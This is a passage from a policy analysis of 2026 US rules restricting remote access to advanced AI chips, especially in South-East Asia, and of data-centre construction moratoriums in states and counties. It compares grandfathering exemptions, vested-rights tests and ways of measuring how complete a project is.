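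The control also applies after delivery. Suppose a cloud company in Thailand bought 2,000 chips in 2025 to serve local banks, and in 2027 it wants to rent them to a Chinese AI laboratory. The original sale was lawful, but the company would need a licence for the new use.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considered them less of a threat. This exemption is hard to police because an operator can switch its chips to another use in an afternoon, and an inspector cannot tell from the hardware how it will be used later.

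The second requirement is a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It applies regardless of who the final customers are. Companies with US headquarters are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers therefore needs a licence for its next servers because of where it is, while an American company in the same town needs one only if it plans to rent a significant amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

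Neither requirement covers computing inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100 chips could come under the control if the chips are in Malaysia, but not if they are in Virginia, because they would not leave the United States.

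### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS set the threshold for a "significant" amount at a total processing performance (TPP, the US measure of computing power) of 12,000,000. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 95 standard servers with eight chips each.

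Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each new generation of chips will reach it with fewer units. Even 760 H100s are a small installation, needing about one megawatt of power including cooling. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

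The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use, whatever the size of the site. A campus with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company is below the threshold, while a hall with 800 H100s, all rented to the same company, is above it.

BIS counts linked data centres together. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has two data centres in different towns and rents 400 H100s in each to a Chinese customer. Each provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is well below the threshold. If they are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the control applies.

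A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and on a literal reading all ten would be below the threshold. The company would then have 7,000 chips in ten separate groups. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs very fast connections between chips, but reasonably well for running a finished model for many users.

BIS was less clear about whether several Chinese customers at one site count together. Its introduction to the rule refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity". Three unrelated customers with 300 H100s each would exceed the threshold if counted together, but not if counted separately. A similar rule should state whether customers' shares are added together.

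### Thirty days for shipments and ninety for services

The 30-day savings clause covers chips that were already on their way on 19 November, and it ends on Saturday 19 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the SemiAnalysis article, gives the deadline as Monday 21 December. The deadline for public comments also seems to have moved to the next working day. Its sixtieth day, 18 January, is a public holiday, and Morrison Foerster gives the deadline as 19 January. A company whose shipment is running late should check the date in the regulation before relying on the extra two days.

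A similar clause in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 illustrates the conditions that BIS attaches. Chips qualified if they were "en route aboard a carrier" to a port on 15 May 2025 and the export was complete by 14 June, according to JD Supra. Under that wording, chips on a lorry heading to the port qualified, but chips in the seller's warehouse did not, even if the buyer had paid and the customs papers were ready.

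A separate provision, section 744.24(b)(3), gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers a 90-day wind-down period, which ends on 17 February 2027. BIS decides on licence applications case by case. Applying by that date is not enough to meet the deadline, so an operator that applies in good time could still miss it if BIS is slow. A fairer provision would let the service continue until BIS had decided.

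The 90-day period appears to help only data centres that had passed the threshold before the rule was published. An operator that was renting 600 H100s to a Chinese customer in November and adds 300 in December would need a licence immediately, because it was not providing a significant amount when the rule was published.

### Whether renting out chips was an export

BIS said in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore rent lawfully purchased chips to a customer in Beijing, although shipping the same chips there would have required a licence.

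The Bureau of Industry and Security now describes its control on remote access as "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already needed a licence to send these chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, and officials argue that such a company could also use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, spying or cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

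This is a strong reason to change the law, since a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on purchased chips. It is a weaker reason to penalise companies that relied on the old opinions, because people who call a practice a loophole more or less admit that it was legal.

For new shipments, BIS avoided directly contradicting its earlier opinions. It still regulates the movement of the chips, and treats renting them to Chinese customers as a use that needs a licence. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it.

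Neither method works well for a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since before the rule, because the chips do not move and their use does not change. Its operator could argue that export law covers nothing it has done since 19 November. That may be why BIS warned such operators to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", rather than ordering them to stop.

The warning could mean that the service becomes unlawful after 17 February, or that the operator may continue it but will have trouble getting more American chips. That difficulty would matter little to a data centre that is already full and needs only spare parts and software, but it would severely affect one with half its racks still empty.

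Morrison Foerster objects to a different part of the rule, saying that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. It advises data centre operators to assess their enforcement risk. A wind-down period does little for a company if officials might still punish it for what it did beforehand. If BIS believes that some of these deployments already needed a licence, an operator that applies for one now may be supplying evidence against itself. Drafters who want operators to apply could state that officials will not treat an application as an admission.

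The rule's unusual origin may have contributed to its conflict with the old opinions. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

Congress may settle whether BIS has power over remote access. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly bring remote access under export-control law. Opponents of the rule can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. Supporters of the rule can reply that legislators often write an existing power into statute to end legal disputes about it.

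### Three cases under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers has ordered 100 servers, each with eight H100s. Nanos and colleagues infer from Malaysian and Indonesian trade statistics that an AI server costs $350,000 to $450,000, so the order costs about $40 million. The servers left Taiwan by ship on 15 November and were at sea when the rule took effect.

The company now needs a licence to import chips into Malaysia, but the savings clause should cover this shipment if it met the old rules and arrives by the December deadline. If a customs dispute delays the servers until January, the company will need a licence. The state of its building makes no difference. The clause does not cover what the company does with the chips afterwards. If it rents all 800 to a Chinese laboratory in the new year, it exceeds the threshold and needs a licence under section 744.24.

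Now suppose the company paid for the servers in October but they were still in the supplier's warehouse on 19 November. They were not en route, so the savings clause does not apply and the supplier cannot send them without a licence. Whether the company gets its $40 million back depends on its contract. The supplier can probably sell the servers to someone else, but the buyer may be left paying interest on an empty building. The supplier might have been able to deliver the order if the servers had left for the port a day before the rule took effect. It would also have been able to deliver if the buyer had an American parent company, because the licence requirement for Malaysia does not apply to companies with US headquarters.

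The third case is a Malaysian-owned data centre with room for 4,000 H100s. The operator has installed 2,000 and has rented 1,500 of them to a Chinese AI company since 2025. The rented chips provide about 23.7 million TPP, nearly twice the threshold, so the operator has until 17 February to obtain a licence.

If the operator does not expect to get a licence, it could end the contract or reduce the tenant's share to about 750 chips, just under the threshold. It would then have at least 750 chips without a customer, while other operators in the region had the same problem. If the tenant were an online retailer that used the chips only to recommend products, the operator could keep the contract without a licence.

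The operator might prefer to sell the chips, but it would need a licence even to sell them to a Malaysian company, because the country licence requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia. The simplest lawful buyer would be a company headquartered in the US, which would probably know that the seller has few alternatives.

Being half full gives the site no advantage under the US rule. The operator needs a licence to bring the other 2,000 chips into Malaysia, and it may also need one under section 744.24 as long as the Chinese tenant stays above the threshold. If officials measured completion by installed chips, the site would be 50 percent complete under China's 30 percent rule and would at least get a review. The US rule puts more pressure on the operator because half its hall is empty and it still needs American chips.

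### Effects by early December 2026

Suppliers seem to be more cautious than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship existing orders. If the halt has no exceptions, it also affects buyers with US headquarters, which need no licence for those countries. A savings clause allows a delivery but does not require it, and a supplier under investigation for smuggling may decide that a legal sale is not worth the risk.

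Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed business may return once companies have licences.

Malaysia has the most to lose from the new restrictions. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion, and Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The trade minister told data centre operators to comply with the restrictions, according to AsiaOne. A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres,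 said projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money.

A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity operators had signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and the capacity was already partly speculative before the rule. The manager said operators had signed large electricity contracts early to fix the price, because the likely profit could exceed the penalty for not using the power. Half of that power was reserved for Chinese clients. Many of these projects were therefore little more than a power contract, and cancelling them wastes much less than cancelling a half-built site.

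Some of this began before the new rule. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), published three days before BIS released the rule. Lenders were already worried about a smuggling investigation and the prospect of tighter controls.

On 24 November the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. Malaysia's investment agency then had to tell data centres not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services. A Malaysian data centre with one of them as a tenant can hardly count on the 90 days, because its own government has told it not to serve that tenant.

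### Estimates of smuggled and rented computing power

The more computing power Chinese companies already rent abroad, the more an exemption for existing services weakens the control. Smuggling is easier to estimate than renting, because physical goods appear in trade statistics. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this is equivalent to about a million H100s. Newer chips use more power, so the real number of chips is probably lower.

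Part of the evidence is a mismatch in customs records. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan reports to China. Taiwan records the country to which it sends a server, while China records the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues infer from the servers' high average price that many of them hold AI chips, and they put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

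That method is reasonable for finding a large flow of expensive servers but poor for counting restricted chips, because an average price doesn't show which chip model a server contains. It also misses rentals, because when a Malaysian company rents its chips to a Chinese customer, the hardware stays in Malaysia and customs records nothing. BIS could get a better figure from the licence applications due by February, although operators who fear prosecution may not apply.

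### Longer notice and exemptions for contracts

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies more time than the November 2026 rule, which allows 30 days for shipments en route and none for new ones. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, 120 days later. Its 30-day savings clause then let shipments already on their way in mid-May finish as late as 14 June, 150 days after publication.

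The 120-day delay would have given the supplier months to send the servers in the Malaysian company's warehouse. But it also covered buyers who had not yet ordered anything. They could place an order in February and receive it in April, and companies had stockpiled chips before earlier controls. This is why Kaplow ranked delay below grandfathering.

The delay also gave opponents time to defeat the rule. A new president took office five days after publication, and chip companies and allied governments protested. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Nobody had to meet the deadline, so the episode is not evidence that 120 days is long enough for companies to adjust.

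The US outbound investment rule restricts American investment in some Chinese technology companies, but it lets investors honour certain binding commitments they made beforehand, such as a promise to pay money into a fund when its managers ask for it. A similar exception for chip contracts would protect the Malaysian company that paid in October, and it would identify buyers who had relied on the old law more accurately than a shipping date would.

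Contracts are harder to use as a qualifying event for chips than for investments. An investor normally promises a fund a fixed sum, but a chip supply agreement may run for years and let the buyer choose the quantity later. A large cloud company could exempt several years of purchases by signing one contract. Both parties may also want the contract to look older than it is, while a shipping record usually comes from a carrier with no stake in the exemption. A drafter could limit these problems by exempting only firm orders with a fixed quantity and an early delivery date, and by requiring a bank record of a substantial payment made before the government announced the rule.

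## Data centres already permitted or under construction when a building pause begins

A US city that pauses data centre construction cannot necessarily stop every project, because some developers may already have a vested right to build. States have different rules for when a developer acquires that right. In some states a complete permit application is enough, but in most the developer needs a permit and must also have spent substantial money or started building in good faith.

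### Two tests for a vested right

In Washington State, officials must judge a complete building permit application by the zoning rules in force on the day the developer files it, even if the council later changes them. In Hull v. Hunt (1958), the state's supreme court preferred this rule because it sets a definite date and judges need not investigate what a developer spent or intended.

California, like most states, protects developers at a later stage, after they have spent money in reliance on a permit. In 1976 its supreme court ruled against Avco, a developer that had spent more than $2 million preparing land near the coast but had no building permit when a new law took effect. The price of the land usually doesn't count, and a court may also disregard work that a developer rushed through after learning that a ban was coming.

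California's test is closer to Shavell's reasoning, because it depends on whether the developer has spent money it cannot get back. Washington's test can protect a project that exists only on paper, but it is much easier to apply, because an official needs only the application's date and a list of the documents it had to contain. Under California's test, a court must decide how much spending is "substantial", which is awkward for data centres. Epoch AI's figures put the cost of a site with 200 megawatts of server power at about $8.8 billion. Foundations costing $15 million are a large investment by ordinary standards but less than 0.2 percent of that total.

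North Carolina uses parts of both tests. Its statute on development moratoria generally exempts projects that have a valid building permit, projects with a special use permit application that officials have accepted as complete, and projects whose developers have spent substantial sums in good faith relying on an earlier approval. Charlotte's pause follows state law on these exemptions, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

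A lawsuit in Chatham County, North Carolina, may test what kind of approval is enough to exempt a project from a pause. The developer of a planned 750-megawatt data centre says it spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit confirming that the zoning allowed the project, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. In its complaint, Eco TIP (2026) asks the court to rule on whether the county's moratorium is valid and to declare that the project has vested rights. It also argues that the project is exempt even if the moratorium is valid. The developer has a much better case if the court looks at the permit or the dollar amount than if it looks at the share of the project completed, because $11 million is only about 0.03 percent of what a site of that size would cost with its chips.

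### One project under both tests

Suppose a company plans a 200-megawatt data centre and the city adopts a ban on 1 May. Whether the company can still build it depends on how far the project has got by then.

| Company's position on 1 May | Complete-application test | Permit-and-spending test |
|---|---|---|
| Has bought land for $20 million but has not applied | No right | No right |
| Applied in March without a required drainage plan | No right | No right |
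| Filed a complete application in March and is waiting for a decision | Vested right | No right |
| Received its permit on 20 April and has spent $200,000 clearing trees | Vested right | Probably no right |
| Received its permit in February and has poured $15 million of foundations | Vested right | Probably a vested right |
| Received its permit in February but poured the foundations only after the council announced the ban | Vested right | Depends on whether a court finds good faith |

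The tests differ most for a company that has submitted a complete application but has no permit. In Washington, officials must decide the application under the old rules, though they can still refuse the permit if the design breaks one of them. In California, the company has to wait for the ban to end, however much it has paid its engineers.

The right also covers only what the application or permit describes. If the company applied for one hall and planned to apply for three more later, the ban would normally stop the other three. A developer who builds in phases therefore has a reason to get the whole campus approved at the start.

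### New York pauses applications that officials had not accepted as complete

New York became the first state with a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to hold any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a large data centre, unless DEC had determined the application complete before that date. According to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, a large data centre is one that uses or can use at least 50 megawatts, counting buildings on adjoining sites together.

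In New York, a project qualifies for the exemption when DEC decides that its application is complete. In Washington, a developer who files a complete application is protected from a ban imposed the next day. A New York developer could have filed every document in June and still missed the exemption because DEC had not finished checking them by 14 July. New York's rule makes it harder to qualify with a rushed application, but it also makes the exemption depend on how quickly officials work.

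The order does not exempt a project just because construction has started. Suppose a company near Buffalo has a local building permit and has poured the foundations for a 120-megawatt site. It applied in May for a state air permit for its backup generators, and DEC was still asking for more information in July. The company can keep building under its local permit, because the order does not affect local approvals, but it cannot get the air permit until the pause ends. A vested right under local zoning law would probably not help, since it does not entitle the company to a state permit.

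According to MeriTalk, the order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including Empire AI, a state-backed university computing consortium. A site that needs no discretionary permit from DEC can also go ahead. Existing data centres can keep running, but Kosek and Lee (2026) told builders in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the order also covers permits for expansion. Read literally, it would make an existing 60-megawatt site wait for a permit to add even two megawatts.

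The governor's press release gave a one-year limit for the pause, but the order itself contains no such limit, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The department must publish a related paper on grid connections by 12 February 2027. For a developer with an application on hold, the missing deadline may matter more than the exemption, because a lender can plan for a one-year delay more easily than for one of unknown length.

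The state legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June. For one year, it would stop state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). A 30-megawatt project can therefore proceed under the governor's order but would have to wait under the bill.

The shelved bill would also place duties on existing sites. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports that new and existing data centres would have to meet energy-efficiency goals. An existing large site that added 20 megawatts or more would have to pay for local benefits such as home energy improvements and measures to limit its effects on water. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, warned that the bill could affect existing facilities and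 reported that large data centres would have to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. An operator could therefore be exempt from the construction pause and still face higher running costs. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, thought a veto was likely by the end of the year.

### Seattle exempts two projects that had entered the permit process

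Seattle adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026. Two projects entered the permit process shortly before it took effect. One is a six-storey data centre at Third Avenue and Virginia Street, where the developer Digital Realty would rent space to other companies. The other is a nine-storey building in SoDo, an industrial district south of the city centre. Krieg reported in October that together they would add nearly 100 megawatts to the city's peak demand, which can reach 2,000 megawatts.

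Digital Realty had not started building by then. An art gallery and music venue still occupied the building the company plans to demolish. A court applying California's test would probably have found no vested right, because the company had no finished permit and had built nothing. Seattle's exemption exists because Washington law protects developers much earlier.

The exemption has not guaranteed approval. In October, the city's construction department was still considering whether to require more environmental review of the downtown project, as the climate group 350 Seattle was urging. Such a delay can cost a developer as much as a short moratorium. Seattle was also more generous than New York to existing data centres, because its moratorium allows them to expand.

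### York County leaves the unbuilt part of a campus in doubt

In York County, South Carolina, the technology company QTS had started only a few of the nine buildings planned for a large data centre campus when the council took up a nine-month moratorium in June 2026. A county spokesperson said the moratorium would apply to all projects "except those which have established vested rights", WSOC-TV reported.

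The exemption probably protects the buildings under construction, but the county's statement left the status of the others unclear. WSOC-TV's *How a nine-month data center moratorium in SC impacts projects under construction* (2026) reports that neighbours asked for clarification and that QTS said it was continuing to develop the campus in line with local requirements. South Carolina's vested-rights statute protects a site-specific plan for a limited period once a local government has approved it. If the county approved one plan for all nine buildings, QTS has a good argument that the statute protects them all. If it approved each building separately, the moratorium could stop those without approval.

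The council passed the moratorium 7–0 at the second of three votes, with the last due on 13 July. The measure stops officials from considering or issuing several kinds of development approval in the county outside its towns, according to WRHI's *York County Council Passes Second Reading of $1.5 Billion Biopharma Deal* (2026). It would therefore affect a QTS building that still needed one of those approvals, even if the building next to it was nearly finished.

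York County had already used an earlier cutoff date for a different rule. In March the council voted 5–2 to require a public review for data centres in industrial zones, and applied the stricter standards to any plan submitted after a special meeting on 6 February, according to Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Advances Stricter Data Center Regulations* (2026). The council relied on the "pending ordinance doctrine", under which a government can apply a rule it is still considering to new applications. A developer who filed in late February, before the vote, was therefore still subject to the stricter standards. In Washington, the old rules could have applied to the same application if it was complete.

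Spartanburg County, also in South Carolina, was clearer about current projects. Its council took a first vote in favour of a one-year moratorium on future data centres while a $2.8 billion project was under development, according to The Voice of Blythewood's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026). Four days later, hundreds of residents went to a meeting with state environmental regulators about that project, which worried them most but which the moratorium did not cover.

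### State and national bans need clear exemptions

Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause in April 2026 because it did not exempt one particular project, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Georgia's proposed House Bill 1012 included an exemption for projects with earlier approvals. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advised developers to keep records of their timelines, approvals and dealings with utilities so they could show they qualified for such exemptions.

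Congress would have more freedom than a city or county to stop these projects, because a federal statute overrides conflicting state law. A developer could not use Washington's application rule to escape a national moratorium like the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026. Unless Congress wrote an exemption, the owner of a half-built site would probably have to claim compensation for a taking of property. US courts seldom award such compensation when a regulation leaves the owner other profitable uses for the land.

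The verb in a national ban could decide what happens to half-built sites. A ban on "beginning construction" would spare them if their owners could show that construction had already begun. Tax and air-pollution law already define when construction begins, as the next section explains. A ban on "constructing" data centres would stop work at every unfinished site, and a ban on "expanding" them could prevent an operating campus from adding its next hall. A drafter should also say whether installing chips in a finished building counts as construction.

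The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, another 2026 bill, mainly targets a kind of AI, so an exemption for buildings would not settle whether their owners could use them for prohibited work. A company might be allowed to finish a $44 billion site but not to run the AI system it designed the site for. Drafters of such a ban need separate rules for the building, the chips and the AI development done there.

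### Why 300 local bans delayed only three projects

Maya Barkin, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, counted the three delayed projects by reviewing each affected project. By October 2026, areas with moratoriums had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, and Barkin expected delays to 2.3 gigawatts of it, or 11 percent. An earlier version of the study, in September, had found delays to 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*).

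The rest escaped because, as Tom's Hardware summarised it, most moratoriums miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline". A ban misses the site if nobody planned to build much there. It misses the permit if the project already has the approval that officials have stopped issuing, or never needed it. It misses the timeline if the project doesn't need its next approval until after the ban ends. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) explains that SemiAnalysis follows individual sites through local filings and satellite images. These are a better basis than company announcements for judging whether a project escaped, although the firm sells its forecasts and has a commercial interest in defending them.

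Location explains much of the small effect. At least 45 percent of the capacity expected in 2027 (17 of 38 gigawatts) is in places with no local ban, and the share is higher if some of the 21 gigawatts in moratorium areas are due later. Many bans also cover places where developers had little under way. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centres in four Indiana counties with moratoriums and nothing planned there beyond an early stage. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its legislature passed the statewide pause. The research group Data Center Watch reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) that local and state governments were increasingly acting before anyone had proposed a specific project.

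About 18.7 of the 21 gigawatts inside moratorium areas escaped delay because of exemptions and timing. Barkin and colleagues say most of the exposed capacity either was already protected or did not need the affected approval until after the pause. They do not give a separate total for each group, so 18.7 gigawatts is an upper limit on the effect of exemptions, and the real figure is probably well below that. Many pauses last between five months and a year, while large sites take years to build, so a project can easily have no application due during the pause. A project that already has all its permits also escapes a ban on new permits, whether or not the ban contains an exemption.

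Some bans are also withdrawn before they can delay much. Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, and a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning powers. The commissioners withdrew the ban two weeks after adopting it, and the developer later dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale. A more generous exemption for existing projects would not have answered the developer's main argument, that the county had no power to impose the ban.

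Data Center Watch found that at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). This much larger count is not limited to moratoriums, because local opposition can also stop a project through a refused rezoning or a lawsuit. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most cancellations affect speculative projects without equipment, finance or a grid connection, which their forecasts largely leave out.

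Leaving those projects out is reasonable when forecasting next year's capacity, but it understates what bans may do later. A developer can take more than four years to buy land and open a data centre on it, so a 2026 ban that stops early projects will have little effect on capacity in 2027. By Shavell's reasoning, a government should stop these early projects first, because their developers have spent the least money that they cannot recover.

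Most projects due in 2027 are far enough along to qualify for an exemption based on construction progress. About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 leading states were already under construction by November, according to Barkin and colleagues. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel 2026), an article about the worldwide buildout, lists 40 campuses that together have more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027, most of them more than half finished. If officials measured physical construction, a 30 percent threshold like China's would exempt nearly all of those campuses.

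Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. They regard a freeze on state permits in Texas as the biggest risk. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres on 21 September, which affects power plants that developers want to build on their own sites. A developer with a local building permit may therefore be able to finish the halls but have no lawful way to power them. Barkin's figure of 2.3 gigawatts does not include the effect of this freeze.

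Texas officials could lift the freeze after the state's grid operator finishes an audit and another agency finishes reviewing water use. The audit report is due around 10 December. Elsewhere, the November elections may bring more statewide pauses. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) bases its estimate on a database of individual projects. Developers can't avoid a statewide pause by moving to the next county, so more of them will depend on the wording of its exemption.

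## Measuring how complete a project is

An exemption for projects that are more than a certain percentage complete needs to define completion, because the same site can be more than half finished by one measure and 0% finished by another. Most of the difference comes from chips, which are expensive and arrive late in the project.

Suppose a developer budgets $4.0 billion for a data centre. The shell costs $0.4 billion, power and cooling $0.8 billion, chips and servers $2.6 billion, and everything else, such as final testing, $0.2 billion. On the cutoff date, the shell is finished and the power and cooling systems are half done. A tenth of the chips are on site, still in their crates. The power is not on, and the developer has spent none of the $0.2 billion set aside for final testing and other items.

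| Measure | Formula | Evidence needed | Main weakness | Result for this site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent | Cost incurred ÷ total expected cost | Invoices, delivery records and the current budget | Expensive deliveries count as progress before anyone installs them | 26.5% |
| Physical work done | Each part's share of the work × the fraction finished, added up | A surveyor's report, checked against the drawings | The result depends on how much weight each part gets | 57% if weighted by construction cost |
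| Construction milestones | Milestones passed ÷ milestones listed | Dated certificates | Work between two milestones counts for nothing | 40% on a list of five |
| Power capacity switched on | Megawatts in service ÷ megawatts planned | The utility's records and test reports | Stays at zero until late in the project | 0% |
| Chips installed | Computing power installed ÷ computing power planned | An inventory of models and serial numbers | Owners can move chips and change their plans | 0%, or 10% if delivery is enough |

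### Share of the budget spent

The developer has incurred costs of $0.4 billion for the shell, $0.4 billion for half the power and cooling, and $0.26 billion for the delivered chips. The total is $1.06 billion, or 26.5 percent of the budget.

If the developer has also paid a 30 percent deposit, about $0.7 billion, on the chips that have not arrived, counting it brings the site to 44 percent complete. If the exemption counts money "committed" instead of costs incurred, a firm order for all the chips counts in full and the site is at least 85 percent complete. By Shavell's reasoning, only the part of a deposit that the developer cannot get back or use at another site should count.

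The total expected cost is a forecast, so the percentage can change without any new construction. If the price of the undelivered chips falls by 20 percent, the expected total drops to about $3.5 billion and the site passes 30 percent. If chip prices rise, a site just above the threshold can fall below it.

### Why accountants leave out uninstalled materials

Construction contractors have the same measurement problem when they decide how much revenue to record before a job is finished. Many use the cost-to-cost method, which divides the costs incurred so far by the total expected costs. A contractor that has spent $4 million of an expected $10 million treats the job as 40 percent complete and records 40 percent of the price as revenue.

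The method goes wrong when a contractor buys something expensive long before installing it. The IFRS Foundation, which sets accounting standards for much of the world, gives the example of a contractor refurbishing a building for 5 million. The contractor expects to spend 4 million, including 1.5 million on lifts from another manufacturer. At the end of the year the lifts are on site, but the contractor will not install them until June. It has spent only 0.5 million on other work.

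The contractor leaves the lifts out of both the costs incurred and the total costs, so the job is 20 percent complete (0.5 million out of 2.5 million). Including them would make it 50 percent complete. The contractor records revenue from the lifts equal to their cost, so its profit for the year is 200,000 rather than the 500,000 that the 50 percent figure would give.

IFRS Foundation guidance suggests this adjustment when an item is a large part of the total cost, the customer controls it well before the related work, and the contractor had little to do with designing or making it. The item must also not count as a separate product under the contract. Data centre chips fit most of this description, since they are 65 percent of the cost in the example and the builder usually buys them from another company.

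Leaving the chips out of the example gives $0.8 billion out of $1.4 billion, or 57 percent. This raises the data centre's figure because most of the chips have not arrived, whereas the same adjustment lowered the contractor's figure because all the lifts had. A drafter who excludes chips must also exclude them from the total. If uninstalled chips don't count as progress but the whole chip budget stays in the total, the site is only 20 percent complete.

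Accountants also exclude the cost of unexpected waste. If the developer had poured a faulty foundation and spent an extra $40 million replacing it, counting that money would raise the site's measured completion from 26.5 to 27.2 percent.

These accounting rules exist to stop contractors from recording profit too early. A developer building for itself may have no customer contract to account for. A regulator can use the same calculation but still has to decide whether chips should count towards completion.

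### Physical work and milestones

A measure of physical work avoids the problem of chip prices but needs a weight for each part of the project. If each part is weighted by its share of the construction budget, the example site is 57 percent complete. If the shell, the power and cooling, and the remaining work each count for a third, it is 50 percent complete. If only the floor area under a roof counts, it is 100 percent complete.

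A site survey can also miss work done elsewhere. Manufacturers often assemble power and cooling equipment in factories and deliver it in large modules. If the surveyor counts only what is on site, a cooling plant that is three-quarters finished in a factory adds nothing to the completion figure, even if the developer has paid for most of it.

Milestones are easier to document. The 40 percent figure in the table assumes five milestones: foundations finished, shell finished, power on, chips installed and final tests passed. The site has passed two. If the regulator added a sixth milestone for signing a grid contract, and the developer had already signed one, the site would be 50 percent complete.

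A drafter can avoid that problem by naming one milestone instead of a percentage. A rule that exempts every data centre with a finished shell gives a clear answer for this site and doesn't depend on its budget. But it treats a site with a nearly finished shell the same as an empty field, so the choice of milestone matters a lot to developers who are close to reaching it.

### Power switched on and chips installed

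Power is a good measure of how much computing a site can already support, and the utility that supplies it usually has its own records. But as the example shows, a developer could spend more than a billion dollars before the figure rises above zero. An exemption based on power therefore protects operating sites but gives almost no protection to those under construction.

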